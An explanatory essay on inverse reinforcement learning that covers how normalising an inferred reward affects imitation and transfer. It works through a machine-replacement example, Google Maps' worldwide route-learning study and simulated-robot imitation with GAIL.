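# Using rewards learned by inverse reinforcement learning for imitation and transfer, and what normalising them does

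## What inverse reinforcement learning recovers, and what normalising a reward means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, such as a driver, physician, firm or robot, from its behaviour. An analyst starts with a record of the situations the agent met and the choices it made, and tries to infer a reward function, a rule that scores every choice in every situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. Economists have worked on the inverse problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that they have converged on much the same equations.

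They also share the difficulty that many different rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, and no amount of further observation in the same environment narrows them down to one. An analyst who needs a single reward has to choose it by some rule, and normalising a reward means choosing it by an explicit rule. How much the choice matters depends on what the reward will be used for.

### States, actions, policies and values

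Both literatures describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. For example, a machine is in one of two states, good or worn, and each period its owner takes one of two actions, keeping it or replacing it. Keeping leads to a worn machine in the next period, whatever its condition now, and replacing leads to a good one. The dynamics, written P, give the probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. In this example, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. The reward r(s,a) is the score for taking action a in state s, for that period alone. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.5, a reward one period away counts for half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two periods away for a quarter.

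A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following the policy from that state onwards. Q(s,a) is the same sum for taking action a first and following the policy afterwards. The problem is sequential because the choice of action depends on later rewards as well as immediate ones. For example, an owner may replace a machine at a loss today because a good machine is worth more to her tomorrow. An observer who sees only the replacement cannot tell how much of her motive was the immediate reward and how much was the later ones.

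Suppose an observer watches one owner long enough to learn her policy, which is to keep a good machine 80 percent of the time and a worn one half the time. The simplest use of this record is behaviour cloning, which applies supervised learning to it, with states as inputs and actions as labels. Cloning involves no reward and, as Rawat and Rust note, does not assume that the actions were good.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, had two uses for a recovered reward in mind. One was to find out what a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. The other was apprenticeship, which means learning skilled behaviour from an expert. They favoured recovering the reward over cloning the expert's policy because they held that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning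 from humans*. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier dynamics, is likely to make a copied policy unusable, and there is no straightforward way to revise it. A reward remains usable because one can optimise it again under the new conditions. If a replacement machine began to take three periods to arrive, the owner's 80 and 50 percent would be of little help in predicting what she would do next, because those two numbers don't separate her reasons from her circumstances.

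Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite it as a reason to care about the specific reward an agent faces. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model of the old rules is bad at predicting the effects of a new policy. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so there is little past data for predicting the effect of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute how the car market would behave under other rates.

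The argument works only if the inferred reward is correct or nearly so, but imitation can succeed without that. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features and showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance without necessarily recovering that reward. Accumulating the same amount of each feature as the expert is enough.

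### An expert who is usually right

Early work on IRL assumed that the expert always takes the best action. Under that assumption, we can learn very little about the reward from the expert's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action optimal. Cao and colleagues give a less trivial example, in which the action the expert took gets any positive reward and every other action gets zero. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and used a heuristic to deal with it, choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. But there is no particular reason for the expert's own reward to be the one that separates them most sharply.

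An expert who never errs also reveals too little about the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) notes that such an expert's policy shows which action has the highest expected value, but not by how much. The assumption that experts never err fits poorly with data on people, who make different choices in what looks to the analyst like the same state.

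The usual replacement is an expert who takes better actions more often. Such an expert is soft-optimal, and three equations define her:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

The first equation is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value. The second splits that value into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the state the action leads to. The third is a smoothed version of taking the maximum over actions, and V(s) exceeds the best Q(s,a) by at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Substituting the second equation into the third gives the soft Bellman equation, which has V on both sides. Because γ is below 1, this equation has exactly one solution for each reward, so a reward and the dynamics together determine the policy.

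The softness can be explained in two ways. In the economists' version, the owner optimises perfectly, but in each period the value she places on each action also shifts by a small amount that the analyst cannot see. If these shifts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), her choices follow the softmax rule exactly. In the machine-learning version, maximum-entropy IRL, the expert receives a bonus for keeping her choices unpredictable, equal to τ times the entropy of her policy. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, but both explanations give the same equations, so what follows holds for either.

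The parameter τ is the temperature. When τ is near zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and as τ grows, her choices become closer to uniformly random. The first limit on what behaviour can reveal is that it can determine r/τ at best. If every reward and τ both double, Q doubles too, so Q/τ and the policy stay the same. An expert with strong preferences and a high temperature can therefore behave exactly like one with weak preferences and a low temperature. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the standard practice of setting τ = 1, which amounts to measuring rewards in units of the expert's randomness. The rest of the mathematics here does the same.

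### All the rewards that fit one policy

With τ = 1 the softmax rule is just π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)). Take logarithms, replace Q by its definition, and write PV for the expected value of the next state. The result rearranges to

r = log π + V − γPV.

An observer with enough data knows the expert's policy π and the transition probabilities P, but not the expert's value function V, which cannot be observed. Cao and colleagues prove that π and P place no restriction on V. For every function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward under which v is the expert's value function and π is the expert's policy.

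To see why, suppose r is defined by the formula with any v in place of V. Then exp(r + γPv) equals π(a|s) times exp(v(s)). Summing over actions gives exp(v(s)), because the probabilities add up to 1, so v satisfies the soft Bellman equation for this r. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function, and the softmax rule gives back π. (Cao and colleagues take a longer route, through Jensen's inequality.) Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers, while a policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The policy therefore leaves n numbers in the reward free, one per state.

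Any two compatible rewards therefore differ by a term c − γPc, where c is a function of the state. Adding such a term is called potential shaping. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced it as a way to change a reward without changing the behaviour it favours. The agent receives c(s) in state s and loses γc(s′) when it reaches the next state s′. There it receives c(s′), which after discounting exactly offsets the loss. These amounts cancel along any path, leaving only c of the starting state. The agent receives that amount whatever it does, so the added term gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

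Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, without further assumptions about the decision problem, shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes that are always safe. Many other changes are safe for an expert who never errs in one fixed environment, which is the same degeneracy as with the zero reward, but they are not safe for a soft-optimal expert. van der Laan and colleagues state that shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged and that every reward yielding the same policy is a shaping of the true one. The soft model therefore narrows the ambiguity from nearly any reward to one free number per state.

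Setting v = 0 in the formula gives one member of this set, the reward log π. This reward is consistent with v = 0 because the exponentials of log π add up to 1 in each state, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Cloning a policy therefore also gives a reward that explains it perfectly, without requiring knowledge of the dynamics or the discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this log-policy reward to find the others. The formula requires the expert to take every action with positive probability, because otherwise the logarithm is minus infinity.

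The log-policy reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly but explains little of it. Under this reward every state has a value of exactly zero, so the expert chooses on immediate reward alone, and the effects of the real expert's planning are included in the reward itself. If she replaces worn machines because good ones earn well later, log π counts that later income as immediate reward for replacing them. In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) describe the same defect in the original form of maximum-entropy IRL, which in effect treats long-run values as rewards and so lets features of the environment into the reward. Cao and colleagues say that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted expert.

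For some purposes none of this matters. Shaping adds the same amount, c of the starting state, to the value of every policy, so it cancels when one policy's value is subtracted from another's. van der Laan and colleagues prove that log π gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, where value means the plain discounted sum of true rewards. It also correctly predicts how the same expert would choose if an action were removed and the rest of the environment stayed the same.

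Both results depend on the original dynamics and discount factor. Under new dynamics P′, the shaping term c − γPc no longer fully cancels out over time. It leaves γ(P′ − P)c, a real incentive that the true reward does not contain. This is why *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) judges the ambiguity of a reward relative to its use, since two rewards may be interchangeable for one task but differ greatly for another.

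### Choosing one reward by a rule

There is one free number per state, so one condition per state removes the freedom. The general form in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* fixes an average. Choose a reference policy μ, which need not be the expert's, and a known function g of the state, and require in every state that

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), or μr = g for short.

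Most of the conditions in use are special cases.

- An anchor action puts all the weight of μ on one action, whose reward the analyst claims to know in every state. Usually the action is doing nothing and the reward is zero. Rust's 1987 model of bus engine replacement used a zero-reward anchor, and Geng and colleagues argue that a firm which stays out of a market earns nothing from it.
- An outside option is an anchor that may be a different action in different states, such as leaving, or sticking with the status quo. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues in which the reader can always stop reading, at a reward of zero.
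- The sum-to-zero rule makes μ uniform and sets g = 0, so that the rewards in each state add up to nothing.
- A known mean reward comes from a second set of data with outcomes in it. If a hospital recorded how patients fared under the expert's own policy, then μ = π, and g(s) is the average outcome in state s.
- A known value fixes the whole discounted return h(s) from following μ, for instance the long-run results of standard care. This becomes a condition on the reward by taking g = h − γμPh, where μPh is the expected h of the next state under μ.

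The hospital's condition is based on a measurement, and the outside option is an assumption about the world that could at least be true. Requiring the rewards in each state to sum to zero seems to be mostly a convention, since few people believe that an expert's rewards actually do. The convention is fine as long as nobody treats the resulting rewards as the expert's actual preferences or uses them in a new environment.

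The observed behaviour cannot show which of these conditions is right. For any μ and any bounded g, exactly one compatible reward satisfies μr = g. It reproduces the policy as well as every other compatible reward does, so a false normalisation never shows up as a bad fit. Rawat and Rust, whose field has used anchor actions for decades, call the normalising assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong despite the perfect fit, and predictions about new circumstances may fail.

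Geng and colleagues defend the anchor by comparing it with adversarial IRL, a method that trains a reward and a policy against each other. Adversarial IRL recovers the reward only if the reward depends on the state alone and the dynamics are deterministic, and both conditions are hard to meet in economic settings. Their argument seems right, and it shows that anchors are often the better assumption, but it doesn't show that a given anchor is true in a given case.

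The harm a false anchor does depends on whether its error varies from state to state. Suppose the anchor action really earns g(s) + e(s). The recovered reward is then the true reward plus a shaping term, with c(s) equal to minus the discounted sum of the errors that someone following μ would meet from s onwards. If e is the same in every state, the shaping term is a constant, so every reward is off by the same amount. In a problem that runs forever, this changes no decision under any dynamics. If e varies, the error spreads from the anchor to the other actions and can affect decisions when the dynamics change. Predictions of behaviour therefore depend on whether the analyst is right about how the anchor's reward varies across states, and hardly at all on whether its level is right.

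There are other ways to pick one reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the compatible rewards. Many IRL methods make the choice implicitly by restricting the reward's functional form, for example to a weighted sum of a few features. An explicit normalisation has the advantage that readers can see the choice and disagree with it.

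### Computing the normalised reward

Every compatible reward has the form log π + c − γPc, so the job is to find the c that makes the average under μ come out at g. This reduces to evaluating a fixed policy, which is one of the easier tasks in reinforcement learning. Treat log π − g as if it were a reward, and compute the long-run value of following μ under it:

Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_b μ(b|s′) Q(s′,b),

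or Q = log π − g + γPμQ. The normalised reward is then

r = Q − μQ + g,

where μQ is the average of Q over actions under μ. (This Q belongs to the reference policy and is only a tool; it is not the expert's own Q from the softmax rule.)

The reward r meets both requirements. Its average under μ is μQ − μQ + g = g, so the normalisation holds. Replacing the first Q in r with the right-hand side of its equation gives r = log π − μQ + γPμQ, which is the log-policy reward with a shaping term c = −μQ, so r is compatible with the observed behaviour. Under the normalised reward, −μQ is also the value of each state to the expert.

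The equation for Q contains no maximum and no logarithm of a sum, so in a finite problem it is a set of linear equations. Geng and colleagues earlier worked out the case of a single anchor action. They estimate the policy, then Q, then the reward, which is what PQR stands for. With real data, both π and Q need estimating, for example with a classifier and a few regressions. Changing the normalisation takes little computation, since log π stays the same and only the equation for Q needs solving again.

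Researchers can standardise two rewards to compare them, which looks like normalising but has a different purpose. Arora and Doshi explain that raw reward values are a poor basis for comparison. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant changes every entry but not the optimal policy, while two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour. Standardising puts both rewards into the same canonical form, which removes the effect of shaping, and rescales them to a common size. It involves no claim about what the expert gets from any action, whereas normalising does if the analyst means the result as the expert's reward. A normalised reward also keeps its scale, because the scale measures how strongly the expert prefers one course of action to another relative to the randomness in her choices.

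### The machine with its numbers filled in

The owner in the earlier example keeps a good machine with probability 0.8 and a worn one with probability 0.5, and γ = 0.5. Her log-policy reward is log 0.8 = −0.22 for keeping a good machine, log 0.2 = −1.61 for replacing it, and log 0.5 = −0.69 for either action when the machine is worn.

Assume first that replacing is worth 0 in both states. Then μ always replaces and g = 0. Replacing a good machine leads to another good machine, so

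Q(good, replace) = −1.609 + 0.5 × Q(good, replace),

which gives −3.219. Replacing a worn machine also leads to a good one, so Q(worn, replace) = −0.693 + 0.5 × (−3.219) = −2.303. Keeping leads to a worn machine, which μ would then replace: Q(good, keep) = −0.223 + 0.5 × (−2.303) = −1.374, and Q(worn, keep) = −0.693 + 0.5 × (−2.303) = −1.844. Subtracting the value of replacing in each state, keeping is worth −1.374 + 3.219, or about 1.84, when the machine is good, and −1.844 + 2.303, or about 0.46, when it is worn.

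If we now assume that keeping is worth 0 and let μ always keep, the same steps give Q(good, keep) = −0.916, Q(good, replace) = −2.068, Q(worn, keep) = −1.386 and Q(worn, replace) = −1.151. Replacing is then worth about −1.15 when the machine is good and 0.24 when it is worn. The table also lists the log-policy reward, the sum-to-zero reward and the value of each state to the owner.

| Reward | Keep, good | Replace, good | Keep, worn | Replace, worn | Value of good | Value of worn |
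|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacing worth 0 | 1.84 | 0 | 0.46 | 0 | 3.22 | 2.30 |
| Keeping worth 0 | 0 | −1.15 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
| Sum to zero | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 1.72 | 1.50 |

We can check that a row returns the observed policy by adding to each action's reward half the value of the state it leads to, then taking exponentials, which are proportional to the action probabilities. When replacing has reward 0 and the machine is good, the total is 1.844 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 2.996 for keeping and 0 + 0.5 × 3.219 = 1.609 for replacing. The exponentials are 20 and 5, so the owner keeps the machine with probability 20/25 = 0.8. When the machine is worn, both totals are 1.609 and both exponentials are 5, so the probability is 0.5. The state values are also consistent, since each is the log of the summed exponentials, with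 log 25 = 3.22 for a good machine and log 10 = 2.30 for a worn one. When keeping has reward 0 instead, the exponentials are 2 and 0.5 for a good machine and 2 and 2 for a worn one, which give the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5.

When the machine is worn, the first normalised reward makes keeping it the better action for that period by 0.46, while the second makes replacing it better by 0.24. The owner's behaviour therefore doesn't determine even which of the two actions has the higher immediate reward. Under the first reward, a good machine is worth more to her than a worn one, so replacing has a future benefit, and an owner who is indifferent between the actions must be giving up some immediate reward to get it. Under the second, a worn machine is worth more than a good one, which is odd. This follows from assuming that keeping gives the same reward in both conditions, as if wear did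 not affect what the machine produces. Someone who knows about machines would probably reject that assumption, but only because of that knowledge, since the record of the owner's choices is equally consistent with both rewards.

The first assumption, that replacing the machine has a reward of exactly 0, is false, because replacing it surely costs something. But if the cost is the same in both states, say 1, the true reward is the second row of the table with 1 subtracted from each of its four rewards, and the owner would still make the same choices. This argument would fail if a good machine had a resale value and a worn one had none, because the cost of replacing would then depend on the state.

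The rewards still give the same difference in value between policies. Suppose one owner always keeps the machine and another always replaces it, both starting from a good machine. With the reward for replacing set to 0, the owner who always keeps collects 1.844 and then 0.458 in every later period, a discounted total of 2.30, while the owner who always replaces collects nothing. With the reward for keeping set to 0, the owner who always keeps collects nothing, while the owner who always replaces loses 1.151 in every period, a discounted total of −2.30. The difference is 2.30 in both cases, and it is also 2.30 under the log-policy reward. This holds as long as keeping and replacing have the same effects on the machine as before and γ stays at 0.5. If either changes, the first two rewards can lead to different predictions of the same owner's choices.

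## Imitating drivers in Google Maps

Drivers trade journey time against tolls, hills, road surface and other factors, and they reveal these trade-offs only through the routes they take. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg et al., 2024) infers a reward from such routes for the world's road network and is, to its authors' knowledge, the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Rawat and Rust summarise the result as a reward with 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips, that improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. All three figures appear in the paper, but the 24 percent comes from nine cities, and "route quality" there means how often the suggested route exactly matches the one the driver took.

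### From matching features to modelling taxi drivers

The method is based on a 2004 result by Abbeel and Ng. They showed that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner can match the expert's value by matching the expert's expected total of each feature. For a trip, the features might be minutes, kilometres and turns. The value of a policy is w·F, where w is the vector of weights and F is the vector of expected totals. If the learner's F is within distance ε of the expert's, the values of their policies differ by at most ε times the length of w, whatever the weights are.

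Different behaviours can match the expert's feature totals on average. If an expert always drives a 10-kilometre route, a learner who alternates between routes of 5 and 15 kilometres has the same average distance but never drives like the expert. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas, Bagnell and Dey resolved this ambiguity with maximum-entropy IRL, which they applied to taxi routes. Among the probability distributions over routes that match the expert's feature totals, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the method in the same terms for drivers on a road network.

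Under this distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route-choice research, gives the rule for fitting the weights. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is the total of that weight's feature in the recorded trips minus its expected total under the model. Fitting therefore raises a weight when the recorded trips contain more of its feature than the model predicts, and stops when the totals agree.

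*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner, 2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, trained using the same slope. Before Google's study, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) modelled taxis in Porto on a network of 292,604 road segments, with 13,551 trips for training. Google's network has nearly 700 times as many segments, and its training set has about 8,000 times as many trips.

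### The road network as a decision problem

In the Maps study, the roughly 200 million states are road segments, and the actions are the permitted turns from one segment to the next. The dynamics are deterministic because a given turn always leads to the same segment. There is no discounting (γ = 1). A trip ends at its destination, where the driver stays and receives zero reward. All other rewards are zero or negative, so extra driving never adds reward. Forbidden turns have a reward of minus infinity. Only the destination changes between trips.

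The reward for moving onto a segment depends on its predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and similar properties. Barnes and colleagues tried three forms: a weighted sum with 3,900 parameters, a small neural network with 144,000, and a table with a separate parameter for every connection in the road network. The table accounts for the 360 million parameters. A penalty on the absolute size of its entries pushes most of them to zero. The best model adds the table to the neural network. Training started from the costs Google had tuned by hand.

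The demonstrations are anonymised trips by people using the app's navigation. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and matched the rest to the road network. The average car trip was 9.7 kilometres long and covered about 100 segments. The data span two weeks and are divided by date into a training set and an evaluation set. The training procedure processed 110 million routes, and another 10 million were used for validation.

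An app suggested routes to all these drivers as they drove. Tran and colleagues note that a learned reward may reflect selection by the platform, among other things, instead of a stable preference. The reward learned from these drivers probably partly reflects Google's earlier routing. The app's suggestions may also inflate the earlier routing's score in the evaluation, since a driver who follows them matches that routing automatically.

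### Planning across the whole network

Fitting a reward requires repeatedly computing which routes the current reward predicts. Maximum-entropy IRL does this by solving the soft Bellman equation backwards from the destination. In the original algorithm, information spreads outwards by one segment per pass, so a large network needs many passes. Barnes and colleagues start instead from the reward of the single best route to the destination, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. This starting point is already close to the answer because a segment's value depends on a sum over all routes to the destination, and the best route contributes the largest term. It made training 16 percent faster with no loss of accuracy.

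Their main algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, assumes that a driver chooses by the softmax rule for the next H segments and then follows the best route to the end. Setting H to infinity gives maximum-entropy IRL, and H = 1 and H = 0 give two other established methods. With H = 10, the algorithm produced the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers conjecture that people plan similarly, considering many nearby alternatives and approximating the rest.

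They also made training more efficient by changing how they represented the road network. They divided the world into regions, each with its own reward parameters, and merged any segment with only one exit into the segment after it. They split up junctions with many exits, because every junction is given as much memory as the largest one needs. In a test, the merging and splitting made training 2.7 times as fast. The final worldwide model still took 1.4 GPU-years to train, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

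Another problem was that, without discounting, the sum over routes could be infinite. The sum includes routes that go round in circles, and when rewards are close to zero, the number of long routes grows faster than their probabilities shrink. Careful choices of starting values and step sizes avoided this in maximum-entropy IRL, and the problem cannot arise with a finite horizon.

### What the match rates measure

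The comparison has two hand-made baselines. One suggests the fastest route, and the other also penalises things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives the percentage of trips where the suggested route was identical to the driver's.

| Trips | Fastest route | With penalties | Best other IRL method | Receding horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 38.9 | 42.8 | – | 49.6 |
| Cars, nine cities | 40.3 | 42.7 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
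| Two-wheelers, nine cities | 45.1 | 44.8 | 55.5 | 55.6 |

Barnes and colleagues report relative improvements over the penalised baseline of 15.9 percent for cars and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters (15.8 and 24.3 when calculated from their tabulated rates). For cars worldwide, the rate of exact matches rose by just under seven percentage points, and half of all trips still don't match. The average overlap between suggested and actual routes rose by less, from 69.1 to 72.1 percent, which suggests that many of the new exact matches were already close. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, a post on Google's research blog, calls both improvements global, but the researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

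The new algorithm improved accuracy only slightly. It beat the next-best IRL method by 0.23 percentage points for cars and 0.18 for two-wheelers, with p-values of 0.051 and 0.122. The researchers call both differences significant, which requires a threshold well above the usual 0.05, though they note that their test is conservative because they evaluated all methods on the same trips. The form of the reward affected accuracy far more. For cars in the nine cities, the same algorithm matched 45.5 percent of trips with the weighted sum, 46.3 percent with the neural network, 49.3 percent with the table alone, and 50.3 percent with the neural network plus the table.

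All of these results were computed offline on recorded trips, so the 16 to 24 percent is not a measured effect on people who used the new routes. Barnes mentions live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new routes and others the old, and speaks of "intuitive wins", but gives no figures. According to the post, Google computes the reward of every segment once, stores the results, and answers each request with a fast search for the route with the highest total reward.

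### Why any compatible reward will do

Imitation under fixed dynamics needs a reward that puts policies in the right order, and shaping can't disturb the order. To prove this, take any policy η and let Q be its long-run values under the reward r, so that Q = r + γPηQ, where Pη averages over the next state and η's action there. Now replace r with the shaped reward r + c − γPc and try Q + c as the solution:

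(r + c − γPc) + γPη(Q + c) = r + γPηQ + c = Q + c.

Since c depends only on the state, averaging it over η's actions leaves it unchanged, so the two γPc terms cancel. Q + c therefore satisfies the equation for the shaped reward, and it is the only bounded solution because γ is below 1. Averaging Q + c over η's actions in state s changes the state's value from V(s) to V(s) + c(s).

The added c(s) is the same for every policy, so it cancels when any two policies are compared, and the comparison needs no normalisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves this in its theorem on policy comparison. An unknown temperature multiplies every difference by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking.

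Google's problem has no discounting, so that uniqueness argument doesn't apply, but the shaping terms still cancel along any route, leaving only c(origin) − c(destination). Tran and colleagues also show that, with a temperature of 1, the log-probability of a route under the maximum-entropy model, which is the sum of log π along the route, equals its total reward minus the value of the origin. For every route between two given points, the total log-policy reward therefore differs from the total of the drivers' actual reward by the same constant. The best route is the same under both rewards, and it is the one that drivers most often take.

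If Google only wanted to reproduce trips to one destination, it could use the logarithm of a cloned policy as its reward. (With a horizon of 10 segments instead of an infinite one, log π only approximately equals the reward, but shaping still doesn't change any choices.) Any normalisation would change the rewards on the road segments but not the suggested routes.

### New destinations, closed roads and changed traffic

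Google Maps has to answer requests for any destination, so its task goes beyond pure imitation. A cloned policy needs separate choice probabilities for each destination, which in a table multiplies the number of entries by the number of states. One reward works for all destinations, and Barnes and colleagues give this as their reason for learning a reward instead of a policy. This reason is about efficiency and doesn't depend on an interest in what drivers want.

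A small road network illustrates how much an unnormalised reward can do. Drivers travel from O to D through junction A, junction B or both. At O, 80 percent turn towards A and 20 percent towards B. Of those who reach A, three quarters go on to B and the rest go straight to D. The only road from B leads to D. So 60 percent of drivers take O–A–B–D, 20 percent take O–A–D and 20 percent take O–B–D.

Now suppose some drivers want to go to B instead. Under the log-policy reward, O–A–B has a total of log 0.6 and O–B a total of log 0.2, so three times as many drivers should go through A as go directly to B. The drivers' true reward gives the same answer, because O–A–B–D and O–B–D share the road from B to D, so any preference between them must come from the part before B.

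If the road from A to B is closed, the two remaining routes to D each have a total reward of log 0.2, so planning again with log π as the reward predicts an even split. A cloned policy with the closed turn deleted would still send 80 percent of drivers towards A. Planning again corrects this prediction, and it works as well with log π as with the true reward.

Closing a road doesn't turn shaping into a real incentive, as new dynamics usually do, because it removes an action without changing where the others lead. But the predicted even split does depend on the softmax model. Tran and colleagues warn that assuming independent random shocks at each turn restricts how drivers can switch between routes, and that routes that share roads tend to appeal to the same people. Drivers who can no longer get from A to B may mostly continue from A to D, because they already liked the road to A.

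log π doesn't contain enough information to predict how drivers respond to a traffic jam. If the road from A to D becomes ten minutes slower, the prediction depends on how much drivers mind a ten-minute delay, which can't be worked out from a single number per road. The reward has to be a function of travel time, so that we can use drivers' choices on other roads to estimate how much they mind each extra minute.

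The missing normalisation matters again when new roads are added. In the example, the log-policy reward for driving from B to D is zero whatever the road's length, because drivers at B have no alternative. If a planner adds a road from i to j with its correct reward, while all the old rewards include a shaping term c, routes over the new road will be off by c(i) − c(j) compared with the others. To avoid this error, the planner has to know which compatible reward the old numbers represent.

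Restricting the form of the reward, for example to a weighted sum of features, can single out one reward without an explicit normalisation. Shaping terms add up to zero around any closed loop of roads because the driver ends where they started, whereas minutes and kilometres accumulate. If no combination of the features sums to zero around every loop, adding a shaping term to a weighted sum of them gives a reward outside the permitted form. Only one compatible reward of that form is left, and it also determines the weight on a minute of travel. How well it predicts driving in new conditions depends on whether drivers actually weigh those features that way.

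The most accurate Maps model is not restricted in this way, because it has a parameter for every connection. It can reproduce any shaping term that keeps the rewards from becoming positive. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many rewards can produce the same trips. They say that methods pick one using constraints or regularisation, such as the principle of maximum entropy. But maximum entropy alone does not determine the shaping terms, so in their model much of the choice must depend on the penalty on table entries. This penalty favours rewards that need few separate corrections to individual roads, which is sensible for routing but is not evidence about drivers' preferences.

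Some of the largest corrections have nothing to do with drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and training added a large positive term to cancel the resulting cost. In Spokane, the data showed a road as drivable when posts blocked it, and training added a large negative term. Tran and colleagues would assign both facts to the environment, since whether a road is open doesn't depend on what drivers prefer. For imitation, it makes no difference whether the correction goes in the reward or the environment. But if someone locked the gate in Nottingham, the bonus would keep sending drivers towards it until the map or the reward changed. A road in Syracuse is closed only occasionally, so no fixed correction can be right both when it is open and when it is closed.

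The published tests support some of these uses better than others. The held-out trips run between many different points on the same network, so the match rates are decent evidence that one reward can serve many destinations. Tran and colleagues also cite 2023 work in which Zhao and Liang predicted routes to destinations absent from the training data. But accuracy fell when Barnes and colleagues applied one region's reward in another. They attributed the drop to local preferences, though differences in local road data could have the same effect. The table can't be transferred to another region, because its parameters belong to particular roads.

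The researchers used fixed travel times based on past traffic, so they did not test their method on changed traffic. They also did not compare its predictions with what drivers did after a closure or a new toll. Tran and colleagues find that such evidence is scarce across the field.

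## Imitation and transfer on simulated robots

Google's researchers had a map of the whole road network, so they could compute the routes that any reward predicts. This is harder for robots, because their movements vary continuously and the analyst usually has no formula for the dynamics, only a machine or a simulator to experiment with. Much of the research uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator with standard bodies, such as a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", that each come with a hand-written reward function. Researchers can train an expert on that reward, infer a reward from the expert's movements alone, and score the result against the original. They can also move a wall or disable a leg and check whether the inferred reward still leads to sensible behaviour.

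### Training against a discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why someone who only wants to imitate an expert should infer her reward first. Their answer uses a policy's occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), which is the expected discounted number of times an agent following the policy takes action a in state s. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has also copied her policy. Ho and Ermon prove that maximum-entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces exactly this match if nothing restricts the reward. The reward acts as a Lagrange multiplier, weighting each mismatch between learner and expert, and the learner can reach the match without anyone computing the final weights.

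A few recorded runs leave out most of the situations a robot can get into, so matching them exactly is not a sensible target. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, therefore measures the mismatch with a discriminator, a neural network that estimates the probability D(s,a) that a state-action pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The learner acts in the simulator, and the discriminator is trained to make its estimates more accurate. A step of reinforcement learning then changes the learner's policy to earn more of the reward −log D(s,a), which is high for pairs that look like the expert's. These steps repeat until the discriminator can no longer tell the learner's pairs from the expert's.

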